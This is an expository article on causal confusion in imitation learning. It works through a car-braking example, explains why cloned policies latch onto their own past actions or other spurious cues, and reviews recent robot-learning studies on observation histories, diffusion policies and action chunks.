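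*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a past action can reach the policy's present input. The action can change the world, as when braking slows the car, or the designers can feed it to the policy directly. They often have good reason to, because a controller may need its last action to behave smoothly. In the paper's example, a car learns from a human driver how to behave at a yellow light. The driver's previous action predicts the present one almost all the time, so the learner comes to rely on it. If the learner then brakes by mistake, "braking" becomes its next input and it keeps braking, which engineers call latching.

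### The calculation for the car

The policy's inputs are the camera reading and the light, so there are four possible observations. The share of steps in each cell below is the probability of that combination of earlier and present hazard states, multiplied by the probability that the camera is right or wrong. For example, the light is on and a hazard is present at 18.4% of steps, and the camera detects the hazard at 95% of those, which gives 17.48% of all steps.

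| Camera reports a hazard | Light | Expert brakes | Expert does not brake | Chance that the expert brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 17.48% | 0.08% | 99.5% |
| yes | off | 1.52% | 3.92% | 27.9% |
| no | on | 0.92% | 1.52% | 37.7% |
| no | off | 0.08% | 74.48% | 0.1% |

The most accurate policy takes the more common action in each row, so it brakes only when the camera reports a hazard and the light is on. It agrees with the expert on 17.48 + 3.92 + 1.52 + 74.48 = 97.4% of steps. The best light-only policy brakes whenever the light is on and agrees with the expert on 96.8% of steps. The best camera-only policy brakes whenever the camera reports a hazard and agrees on 95.0%.

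The later failure comes from the second row, where the camera reports a hazard and the light is off. Either a hazard has just appeared or the camera has made a mistake. New hazards are rare, so a mistake is more likely, and the best prediction is that the expert will not brake. The policy with both inputs therefore misses the first step of every hazard. This adds few errors on the demonstrations, because the expert brakes anyway, the light comes on, and one step later the policy usually agrees with the expert again.

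In a rollout, only the policy presses the brake. The policy with both inputs brakes only when the light is on, and only braking turns the light on, so if the light starts off, the policy never brakes. The light-only policy never brakes either.

| Policy's inputs | Right on demonstrations | Right in a rollout that starts with the light off | Hazard steps without braking in the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
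| camera | 95.0% | 95.0% | 5% |
| light | 96.8% | 80.0% | 100% |
| camera and light | 97.4% | 80.0% | 100% |

The two policies that use the light are still right at 80% of steps, because the road is clear at those steps. The policies' ranking on demonstrations is the wrong way round for driving. Any number of held-out demonstrations, kept out of training to check the policy, would give the same ranking, because the expert drove in those too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise warns that a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task.

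If the light starts on, the light-only policy brakes forever and is right at only 20% of steps. If a hazard is also present at the start, the policy with both inputs brakes for about 7.6 steps on average, until the camera shows a clear road, correctly or not. The policy then releases the brake, the light goes out, and the policy never brakes again.

The failure is this complete only because these policies always take the likelier action. A policy can instead sample its action using the probabilities in the last column of the first table. In a long rollout, a sampling policy with both inputs is right at 92.3% of steps, down from 96.3% on the demonstrations. This is slightly better than a camera-only sampling policy, which is right at 91.4% of steps in both settings. The camera alone now sometimes triggers the brake, and the light then carries real information about a recent hazard. *Shortcut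 Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting which algorithm suits a problem, makes the similar point that features whose relation to the target changes in deployment can still carry some information that stays valid.

Random choice gives the light-only policy no such benefit. Like the expert, it brakes at 20% of steps, in stretches that average 12.5 steps, but its braking is unrelated to when hazards occur. It is right at 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of steps.

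### Stable proxies and parents

The camera reading and the other input are both only correlates of the expert's braking, and neither is a parent of it. Using the cause therefore can't be why the camera-only policy succeeds where the others fail.

The camera reading is a stable proxy, a variable that doesn't cause the expert's action but keeps its relation to the cause when the policy takes over. That relation depends only on the camera's error rate and the frequency of hazards, and braking affects neither in this example. The light is a spurious correlate, a variable that predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations without causing it but stops predicting it when conditions change, and here a change of driver is enough.

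Other changes would also make the camera-only policy less reliable. If fog raised the camera's error rate from 5% to 30%, the policy would be right at 70% of steps. Less obviously, a change in how often hazards occur can also cause failures. On a quiet road where hazards are present at less than 5% of steps, most of the camera's hazard reports are false alarms, so a policy cloned from demonstrations on that road would never brake. On a busy street, it would fail to brake for any hazard, even though the camera worked as well as before.

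The expert's parents don't have these weaknesses. P(action | parents) is the expert's own rule. It is a single factor in the factorised distribution, and changing the other factors doesn't change it. The fog, the traffic, the wiring of the lights and the driver could all change, and a policy that had learned to brake exactly when a hazard is present would still match what the expert would do. It could go wrong only if the expert's rule changed, for example in a country with different traffic laws, or if the parents took values that the demonstrations never covered. A policy that uses the parents is therefore reliable under the widest class of changes, though other policies can also survive particular changes.

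Invariant causal prediction reverses this reasoning. It looks for features whose relation to the target stays the same across several settings, and treats that stability as evidence of a causal relation. But if the settings differed only in who was driving, the camera reading would pass this test without being a cause. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) applies the idea to imitation.

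A policy can sometimes match the expert by relying on a correlate of a cause it can't observe. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has no microphone and imitates a human driver who reacts to other cars' horns. The car can still match the driver if it has a full view of its surroundings, including the cars behind and beside it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a graphical condition under which ordinary cloning can match the expert's performance. Applying this condition requires knowing the causal graph, including the variables that the policy can't see.

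### Where spurious correlates come from

The light is an effect of the agent's own earlier actions. This is the source of spurious correlation that feedback makes worse, because each wrong action changes the next input in a way that makes the same mistake more likely. But some effects of past actions are also real causes of the expert's next action. A car's speed, for example, results from earlier braking and is also a sound reason to brake, so removing every input affected by past actions would remove some of the expert's real causes.

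The problem is harder when the expert can also see something that the policy can't, as in the car example. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 result for this situation, in which policies trained only on recordings of the expert learn to rely on confounded features. Models that take the whole sequence so far as input, and that learn from their own runs, can eventually recover the expert's behaviour.

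A common cause can create a spurious correlate even when the agent's actions play no part. If the driver brakes at the sound of a horn that the learner can't hear, the learner may attribute the braking to whatever was in view when horns tended to sound. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) uses highway footage filmed from a drone, which doesn't show the tail light of the car in front. In its example, a learner can mimic an optimal driver perfectly and still drive badly. The light-only policy that draws its actions at random shows how this can happen, because it reproduces the expert's joint distribution of light and braking exactly even though its actions no longer depend on the road. A correlate that the agent's actions can't affect doesn't set off a feedback loop, but a policy that relies on it fails when the correlate's relation to the hidden cause changes, for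 example in a city where drivers use their horns to greet one another.

Selecting which demonstrations to keep can create a correlation between independent variables. Suppose it rains at 20% of steps, independently of the hazards, and someone cuts the dull parts from the car's recordings by keeping only steps with braking or rain. The expert then brakes on every dry step in the recordings but on only 20% of the rainy ones. A policy trained on these recordings would brake on every dry road, even with a clear camera reading, because the only dry steps kept with a clear reading are camera errors. Braking and rain both affect whether a step is kept, so that variable is a collider, and selecting on it makes braking and rain dependent. The policy fails as soon as it meets an ordinary dry road, even without feedback.

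Keeping only successful runs has a similar effect. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) study policies that take a desired reward as input and predict what the agent did in recorded runs that earned it. In their example, the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, the second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never gives exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. A policy cloned from those runs also gambles a third of the time, but it doesn't always win, so its average reward is (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 2.5 = −0.17. More data of the same kind would not change this. A recorded reward of 1 is evidence that any gamble taken in that run was won, but asking the policy for a reward of 1 doesn't change the odds of winning.

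*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that such failures occur when the criterion for success doesn't match the quantity that matters. In the gamble, copying the successful runs raises the chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, which would be an improvement if that were the only aim. The copy looks bad only because we judge it by average reward, which counts the size of the losses.

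Driving data go through a similar selection before anyone edits them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that the people who record such data keep most dangerous situations from becoming accidents, so the recordings of risky moments almost always end safely. The paper finds that models of how a traffic scene will develop often predict a safe ending just before a real collision. A policy cloned from the same recordings would also lack examples of what happens when nobody brakes in time.

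Correlates can also come from accidental pairings in the demonstrations. A small set of demonstrations may always show the cup beside the bowl because nobody thought to move the bowl. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a bookshelf task in which the robot should pull a book out horizontally unless another book lies on top of it. The demonstrations pair horizontal pulls with a white background, and the trained robot often pulls horizontally in front of that background even when this makes the upper book fall.

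Pooling many small datasets can produce such pairings on a large scale. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examine Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory has its own cameras, scenes and tasks, so the viewpoint alone can indicate which task the robot is probably doing. They fine-tuned π0, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and demonstrations of another filmed from a second. When the robot was given the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

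Xing and colleagues measure the pairing with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no instructions, with viewpoint and instruction independent within each, they prove that it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and the instructions within each dataset. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C = 0 and the measure is 1. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common instructions in each dataset, C = 4 and the measure drops to 0.5. They conclude that diversity within each dataset weakens the pairing. The formula supports this only in a relative sense. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty and so still rules out half the instructions. It just can't tell which of the remaining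 two applies. Overlap between the datasets, such as the same instruction filmed from both viewpoints, reduces the shared information itself.

A bad reach doesn't move the camera or the bowl, so accidental pairings usually involve no feedback. The policy can work well for as long as the kitchen stays as it was and then fail when someone tidies up. For failures of this kind, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* derives the cost of relying on a spurious feature. Let h be the policy's output, y the correct action, and h̄ the average of h over the values of the spurious feature in deployment, with the other features held fixed. If the spurious feature carries no further information about y in deployment, then

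E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the extra error from reacting to the spurious feature. Suppose a loose wire in the car lights the bulb at a random 20% of steps. The policy that needs both the camera and the light is then wrong at 17% of steps, which the formula splits into 0.133 + 0.037. But in the rollout where the light never comes on, the last term is zero, because a light that never changes can't make the output vary. The whole error of 0.20 is in the first term, so the last term can fail to include the harm that feedback does.

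### Proposition 1

de Haan and colleagues define causal misidentification, also called causal confusion, as the failure of cloned policies that misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. They treat distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, as an intervention on the inputs X. A learner that predicts the expert's action correctly under every such intervention would be robust to all these shifts. Their Proposition 1 concerns the causal graph that such a learner must have.

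Suppose the expert's action A depends on an unknown subset of the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, and the true graph G* has an arrow into A from each input in that subset. The learner's graph Ĝ can differ from G* only in which inputs have arrows into A. If the learner is faithful and matches the expert on P(A | do(X)) for every value of X and A, then Ĝ = G*.

The proof starts by setting the inputs from outside. This removes all the arrows into them, including those from the previous state and action that made them correlate with one another. The only link left between an input and the action is a direct arrow, if there is one. An input without such an arrow is independent of the action, and faithfulness ensures that an input with one is not. P(A | do(X)) is the same for the learner and the expert, so the same inputs are independent of the action in both. Their graphs therefore have the same arrows into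 A, and the rest of the graph is the same by assumption.

de Haan and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but they are fairly demanding. All the expert's causes must be among the inputs. Each input must represent a separate factor, which camera pixels do not. Faithfulness rules out an arrow whose effect happens to cancel. The match must also hold for every combination of inputs, including combinations that no demonstration contains, so a low cloning loss does not establish it.

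The car example violates the requirement that the inputs include the causes, because the hazard is not an input. Setting the camera reading or the light has no effect on the expert, so P(brake | do(camera, light)) is 0.20 for all four combinations. A learner that matched these probabilities exactly would ignore both inputs and, taking the likelier action, never brake. It would be right at 80% of steps, while the camera-only policy, which gets the interventional probabilities wrong, is right at 95%. If the inputs included the hazard, a learner with the right graph would also drive well. The expert would brake exactly when someone set the hazard to 1, so a faithful learner would need only one arrow into braking, from the hazard.

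Proposition 1 also doesn't give a method for finding the graph. The obvious method, searching the demonstrations for inputs that still predict the action once the previous state and action are known, can miss the real causes. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must get up a hill, after adding the previous action to the inputs. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the added input shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the real causes and 0.027 for the added input. The car's motion is deterministic, so its past already fixes its present state, and the real causes provide almost no further information about the action. An algorithm that leaves out an arrow wherever it finds no dependence would conclude that none of the three inputs causes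 the action.

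## Experiments in which more information made a policy worse

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to MountainCar's inputs to see whether it would harm a cloned policy. By the usual reasoning it should not, because a network can ignore a useless input and benefit from a useful one.

### Adding the previous action

They ran the test on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (in which a one-legged robot hops forward), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave only one of them the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, that network received the action as an extra number, and the other received random noise in its place so that both had the same number of inputs. In the Atari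 games, the action appeared as a digit in a corner of the screen, and the other network saw the screen without the digit.

All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but their rewards differed when they had to act. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the network given the digit had lower held-out loss but earned less reward than the one without it.

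The digit in Pong may have added little new information. Both networks received two consecutive frames, and the paddle's movement between frames is already a good indication of the last action. The digit made the action far easier to read, which matters if networks learn simple patterns first.

Because the researchers added the correlate to the data, these tests show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. For a less artificial case, they reprinted Wang and colleagues' 2019 results, in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, with or without a record of the car's recent positions.

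| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (in the everyday sense of stepping in) | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with the history predicted the expert better than the policy without it, but it covered little more than half the distance and collided about twice as often. The collision counts vary so much that their ranges overlap. The gap in distance is large, but the table doesn't report how much the distances vary.

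De Haan and colleagues cite a 2006 off-road robot by Muller and colleagues and ChauffeurNet, a driving network by Bansal and colleagues, as further cases in which past observations made a cloned driver worse. Neither group attributed this to mistaken causes, although Bansal and colleagues tried to stop their network from copying past motion by randomly hiding that motion during training. Codevilla and colleagues then confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving settings in 2019.

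### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, gave these failures a more specific explanation. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 100 steps, then drives for 100 steps after it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every step except the one where the driver sets off, or 99.5% of the time. When this policy controls the car, it keeps repeating its own braking and never sets off.

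They expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the last action from its observations. Two successive camera frames show how the car moved between them, which is often enough to work out what the driver did, even if the action isn't shown on a dashboard or in a corner of the screen.

The light-only policy in the car example is a copycat of this kind. Recording the same drive at ten times the sampling rate would make each hazard last ten times as many steps and raise the policy's agreement with the expert from 96.8% to about 99.7%, without improving the driving.

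A history that the policy's actions can't affect doesn't cause this problem. If the car's policy gets the present and previous camera readings but not the light, its best prediction is to brake only when both readings show a hazard. This agrees with the expert on 96.4% of steps, up from 95.0% with a single reading, because a false alarm on a clear stretch now requires two camera errors in a row. The policy is right just as often in a rollout, because the camera reading is a stable proxy. On a real road, the past frames would also show the car slowing down, so they would depend on the policy's actions.

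To test whether cloned policies copy previous actions, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots, including a two-legged walker, a humanoid and Hopper. The policies saw only joint positions at the current step and the one before, so they needed the earlier step to work out speeds. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's. If the cloned policy was copying, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

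The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller on HalfCheetah, a running robot, 8 times smaller on Hopper and 38 times smaller on the humanoid. Policies whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn less reward, though that comparison rests on only six data points. The walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. With some cloned policies, HalfCheetah never started to move.

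The researchers also examined the Hopper policy's internal features. A small network could predict the previous action from the present action alone with an error of 0.0050. With the features as additional input, the error fell to 0.0004, so the features held a good deal of information about the previous action that was of no use for the present one. A version of the policy trained to discard this extra information earned more than twice the reward, even though its error in predicting the expert's next action was more than ten times as high (0.0095 against 0.0009).

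The policies that saw both steps still earned more reward than those that saw only the present step in five of the six tasks, so these results don't show that the history itself was harmful. Reward rose from −38 to 820 on HalfCheetah, where the expert earned 1,336, and from 363 to 592 on the walker, where the expert earned 2,428. On the humanoid it fell slightly, from 587 to 565, which is well within the variation between training runs. The earlier step supplied speeds that the robots needed, and copying cancelled only part of that benefit. Whether an observation history makes a policy worse overall depends on how much the policy needs it.

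### Diffusion policies that copy too little

The policies in those experiments were trained by regression and output one action for each observation. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions that fits the observations. If experts sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a diffusion policy can pick one side at random, while a policy trained by regression with squared error tends to average the two and steer towards the obstacle.

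Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copycat test on both regression and diffusion policies. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, then divided its error on the expert's runs by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict this way than the expert's. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the regression policies had ratios above 1, as Wen and colleagues' results would suggest. The diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, with actions roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's, even though these policies received 16 steps of history.

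The policies depended too little on past actions, yet adding a history still made them worse. On four tasks with real robots, diffusion policies without a history succeeded in 15% of trials on average. Adding a plain history brought success close to zero on three of the four. When they failed, robots without a history made wrong decisions, such as miscounting the scoops they had transferred, while robots with one had trouble with basic movements and missed grasps or put objects down in the wrong place.

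Torne and colleagues' remedy is past-token prediction, which trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken along with the future ones. Average success on the real robots rose to 70%. In simulation, including more past actions in the training target brought the ratio closer to the expert's and made the policy succeed more often.

This fits their explanation that diffusion policies lose track of their past actions, but a low ratio has other possible causes. A policy that draws a new random sample at each decision may switch between strategies halfway through a movement. A robot that fumbles also moves erratically, whatever the cause. In both cases the poor predictability would be a symptom of the failure. The ratio also measures only dependence on past actions, so a policy with a low ratio could still rely on something else in the old frames, such as the position of a shadow.

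### Longer action chunks

Most of these robots predict a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and carry out some of it before using a new observation. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the predicted chunk strongly affects how well a policy uses its history.

Their main test is a simulated robot that must enter the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons whose layout changes every time. The robot must remember more than the last digit, because the digit after a 1 may be 1, 2 or 3. The policy saw the current view and four past frames, one second apart. The researchers trained it to predict either 10 or 50 future steps, then trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features.

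The classifier worked well for both policies on held-out expert runs. It did worse for both on the policies' own rollouts, and for the 10-step policy it was close to guessing. Sobol Mark and colleagues report that performance worsened 7.2-fold for 10 steps and 2.9-fold for 50, but they describe the measure inconsistently. In the main text they describe an increase in error, while in a caption they describe a decrease, which suggests accuracy. An increase in error seems more likely, because elsewhere they report 86% accuracy on rollouts for what appears to be the same 50-step policy, and a 2.9-fold fall in accuracy would leave at most about 34%.

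The 10-step policy also pressed far fewer buttons correctly. Chunk length made little difference to a comparison policy that was told how many buttons it had pressed, so short chunks seem to hurt mainly the use of history. A policy trained to predict 50 steps still did much better than one trained to predict only 10, even when it carried out just 10 steps before taking a new observation.

A likely reason is that copying doesn't help much with predicting the distant future. In the car example, the expert's last action nearly always matches the present one. But it matches the action ten steps later only 79% of the time, and the action fifty steps later 68% of the time, which is the rate for two unrelated moments. Nothing else in that example predicts so far ahead either, because hazards come and go at random. In the password task, the next fifty steps depend on how many buttons the robot has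 already pressed, so a network trained to predict them can do better by learning the count.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, separate predicting a chunk of actions from executing it without new observations. They kept the prediction at 15 steps and varied how many the robot executed before it used a new observation. Executing many steps without a new observation helped mainly when a policy with a short history was imitating an expert who acted from memory. When the expert's actions depended only on the present observation, or the policy had a long enough history, using a new observation after every step was best or close to best.

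An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that blind execution helped even when the expert used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the cause was either the small training set or the way the demonstrations were selected. The expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and the failed runs were discarded. Whether a run succeeds can depend on its earlier steps, so the remaining demonstrations may resemble those of an expert with a memory.

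If long chunks work because they make the network keep count, then training it to count directly should work even better. Sobol Mark and colleagues tried this by adding a second loss that penalised the network for getting the number of pressed buttons wrong. The network became better at counting on held-out expert runs. On its own rollouts, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, when guessing among seven possibilities would give 14%. Success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. (Success in this task is the share of buttons pressed in the right order, not the share of passwords completed.)

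The proposed explanation is a lack of coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled experts produce only a narrow range of them. If the expert never misses a button, the demonstrations contain no case in which the arm goes down and the count stays the same. A network can then count arm movements instead of button presses and be right on every demonstration, but it will miscount when the robot misses a button. Extra training on the same demonstrations only makes it better at counting arm movements.

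On a real two-armed robot, giving the policy a plain history made it worse in two of four tasks. The table also shows past-token prediction and Sobol Mark and colleagues' method, which uses a vision-language model, a model that can answer questions about images, to pick out a few key moments, such as each time the robot opens a drawer. The policy receives only those frames and the present one, so histories that differ only in unimportant ways give it the same input.

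| Task | Present view only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle (average share completed) | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Some of these gaps are small. In the drawer task, 11.1% is 2 of 18 trials. The marshmallow robot's behaviour is better evidence that history was misleading it. With a plain history, it sometimes made the dropping motion when its gripper was empty, or tried to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. It was replaying the order of events in the demonstrations instead of responding to what was in front of it.

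### Long histories with more data and another network

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on plain histories too early. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks, with histories of 1 to 80 steps. For each task, they used a typical number of demonstrations, half as many and twice as many. They tested each policy in 200 trials.

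Three of the tasks do not require long memory. In the easiest, lifting an object, a longer history did not lower success at any amount of data. In the other two, pushing a T-shaped block into place and fitting a square nut onto a peg, longer histories lowered success when there were few demonstrations, and the drop shrank as demonstrations were added. In the nut task, the drop was no longer statistically significant with 200 demonstrations.

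The remaining two tasks do need memory. The robot moves a block to the centre of the table, withdraws, and then returns the block to the side it came from. When the robot grasped the block, 12 demonstrations were enough for a policy with a long history to work reasonably well. When it had to push, 24 were too few and 48 gave acceptable results. Pushing requires more precision because a small error turns the block and makes the next push harder, whereas a grasp can miss the middle of the block by a centimetre and still hold.

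Agarwal and colleagues also counted how often the robot brought the block back to either side, whether or not it was the correct one. Policies with long histories that brought the block back usually chose the correct side, even with little data. They failed mostly because they couldn't push the block properly. This matches Torne and colleagues' observation that a plain history led to missed grasps and inaccurate placement. In both studies, the history harmed the robot's movements more than its memory of the task.

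The type of network also mattered. The best one used cross-attention, which handles each past frame separately and learns how much weight to give it. FiLM, a common alternative that joins all the frames into one long list of numbers, did about as well with short histories but worse with long ones when data were scarce. A standard diffusion transformer largely failed, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it to about the size of the others.

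The 2019 symptom appeared again in one of these comparisons. With 50 demonstrations of the nut task and a FiLM network, longer histories lowered both the training loss and the held-out loss, but they also lowered the success rate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the expert's runs, followed by distribution shift once the policy acts. With little data, a single policy trained on a mixture of short and long histories matched the success rate of the best short-history policy.

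Two features of the study may make long histories look safer than they are. Each result comes from a single training run. For the simulated tasks, the researchers saved up to 13 versions of each network during training, tested them in rollouts and reported the best one. Someone with only the demonstrations would have to choose a version by held-out loss, which can be misleading for these policies.

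### Where the results conflict

The disagreement over copying is the easiest to settle, because the two findings are about different kinds of policy. Wen and colleagues found that regression policies copy too much, while Torne and colleagues found that diffusion policies copy too little. Torne and colleagues' own regression policies also copied too much.

It is harder to say whether a plain history makes a diffusion policy fail, partly because "plain history" meant something different in each study.

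| | Torne and colleagues | Sobol Mark and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16 steps | 4 or 5 past frames, 1 to 8 seconds apart | up to 80 consecutive steps in simulation, 92 on a real robot |
| Does the plain-history policy also predict its past actions? | no | no | yes |
| Image-processing layers | trained on short histories, then frozen | trained along with the rest | trained along with the rest |
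| Main type of network | transformer | transformer | convolutional, with cross-attention |

Agarwal and colleagues' plain-history policies already included past-action prediction, the main part of Torne and colleagues' remedy, so their good results don't show that a history is safe without it. But removing it had a modest effect. Past-action prediction helped with long histories in two tasks at the typical amount of data and made little difference with less data.

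The studies also disagree about freezing the layers that turn images into features. Torne and colleagues introduced it to save time and memory and reported no loss of performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it cut success on the password task from 55.5% to 43.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that it often helped, though not in the pushing task. These results are compatible if freezing works only with past-action prediction, which Agarwal and colleagues used but Sobol Mark and colleagues' test did not. If so, Torne and colleagues' plain-history policies were a particularly weak baseline, because they had frozen layers and no past-action prediction.

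More demonstrations seem to help on real robots too. Sobol Mark and colleagues used 200 demonstrations of the mug task for their main results and collected 900 in all. The plain-history policy at first got worse as they added demonstrations, perhaps because five operators had worked in different ways, but with enough demonstrations it caught up with the key-frame method.

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in a much simpler setting. A simulated agent starts at 0 and must be at either −1 or +1 after a fixed number of steps. It sees which one only once, at a random moment. Policies that received the full history succeeded less often as the number of steps grew, and their success seemed to level off even as demonstrations were added. The task has no images or difficult movements to explain the failure, but the agent's own position may explain it. Once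 the expert has seen the goal, it moves toward it, so in the demonstrations its recent movement predicts the goal as well as the signal does. An agent that relied on recent movement could drift slightly to one side by mistake and then keep going.

In their robot tasks, Dashora and colleagues also found that diffusion policies given every past step never succeeded, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' policies worked with 80 consecutive steps. The tasks differed, so the findings don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that Agarwal and colleagues' results may not extend to much longer histories.

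The results conflict most sharply on a marshmallow task. The robot must move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then signal that it has finished. The bowl may already contain some, so the robot can't judge its progress by looking. Sobol Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy succeeded in 25% of trials after training on 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the task to their own robot and report high success after 100 demonstrations, based on 20 trials for each network.

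The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer that failed in Agarwal and colleagues' simulations did about as well on the marshmallows as their preferred network. Nor can past-action prediction, because adding it raised Sobol Mark and colleagues' result only to 35%. The frame spacing also differed. Sobol Mark and colleagues' policy saw four past frames three seconds apart, so a handful could fall into the bowl between two frames, while Agarwal and colleagues' policy saw 92 consecutive steps. The robots and cameras were different too, and the finishing signal was a real button in one laboratory and a small platform of red blocks in the other. Agarwal and colleagues point to the difference between the robots, and add that even a badly aimed grasp into a full bowl usually picks up a marshmallow. That would explain why their robot did well, but Sobol Mark and colleagues'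 robot also reached into a large bowl of marshmallows. Training both groups' networks on one robot, with the same demonstrations and both frame spacings, would separate these explanations.

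## Whether more data would cure the error

Agarwal and colleagues found that the harm from a long history shrank as they added demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations, almost none of it would remain if the policy's inputs included everything that makes the expert act, and some researchers conclude that the problem was never causal. But part of the error can remain, however many demonstrations there are, when one of the expert's reasons is missing from the inputs.

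### When the inputs include every cause

Spencer and colleagues argue against the causal reading. In de Haan and colleagues' diagram, the previous state and action influence the present state, and on the causal reading they confound the present state with the expert's present action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the recordings include this supposed confounder. A state s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s), and Spencer and colleagues found no hidden variable in the 2019 experiments that would make the two differ.

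Cloning is then consistent, meaning it converges to the expert's own rule with unlimited data, if the model can represent that rule and the demonstrations cover every state (full support). Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to too little data or to a misspecified model, one that can't represent the rule. The policy's few errors occur when a strongly predictive input, such as the previous action, is misleading, and feedback then multiplies them.

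The two groups are partly talking about different quantities, because a single input can be confounded with the action even when the inputs taken together are not. Suppose the car's camera is perfect, so the policy receives the hazard as well as the light. Given the light alone, the chance of braking is 92% when the light is observed to be on and 20% when it is set on. Once the hazard is also given, the two chances are equal, since the expert brakes exactly when there is a hazard, whatever turned on the light. A policy cloned from both inputs estimates the chance of braking given both, which is the right quantity.

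With a perfect camera, the light adds no information, and a flexible network would learn to ignore it given enough data. But the network can learn this only from steps where the light and the hazard differ, which are the first step of each hazard and the first step after it ends. Together these make up 3.2% of steps. A network that always gives braking a 20% chance has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50. Using only the light lowers the loss to 0.13, and using the hazard lowers it to zero, so the light provides almost three quarters of the possible improvement. About 11% of 100-step drives contain no steps where the two differ, nearly always because no hazard appears.

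A real network must also recognise the hazard in an image, and it will sometimes fail. Let e be the share of steps at which it misjudges, at random, whether a hazard is present. If e is below 2%, the most accurate predictor of the expert brakes whenever it detects a hazard. If e is above 2%, most detections with the light off are mistakes, so the most accurate predictor brakes only when the light is on too. Raising e from 1.9% to 2.1% lowers accuracy on the demonstrations from 98.1% to 98.0%. In a rollout that starts with the light off, the same increase lowers accuracy from 98.1% to 80%, because the car never brakes.

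This fits Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis. The hazard is visible in the image, so a better network or more pictures of pedestrians could bring e below 2% and cure the failure. Someone watching only the held-out error would hardly notice the change.

### How small errors add up

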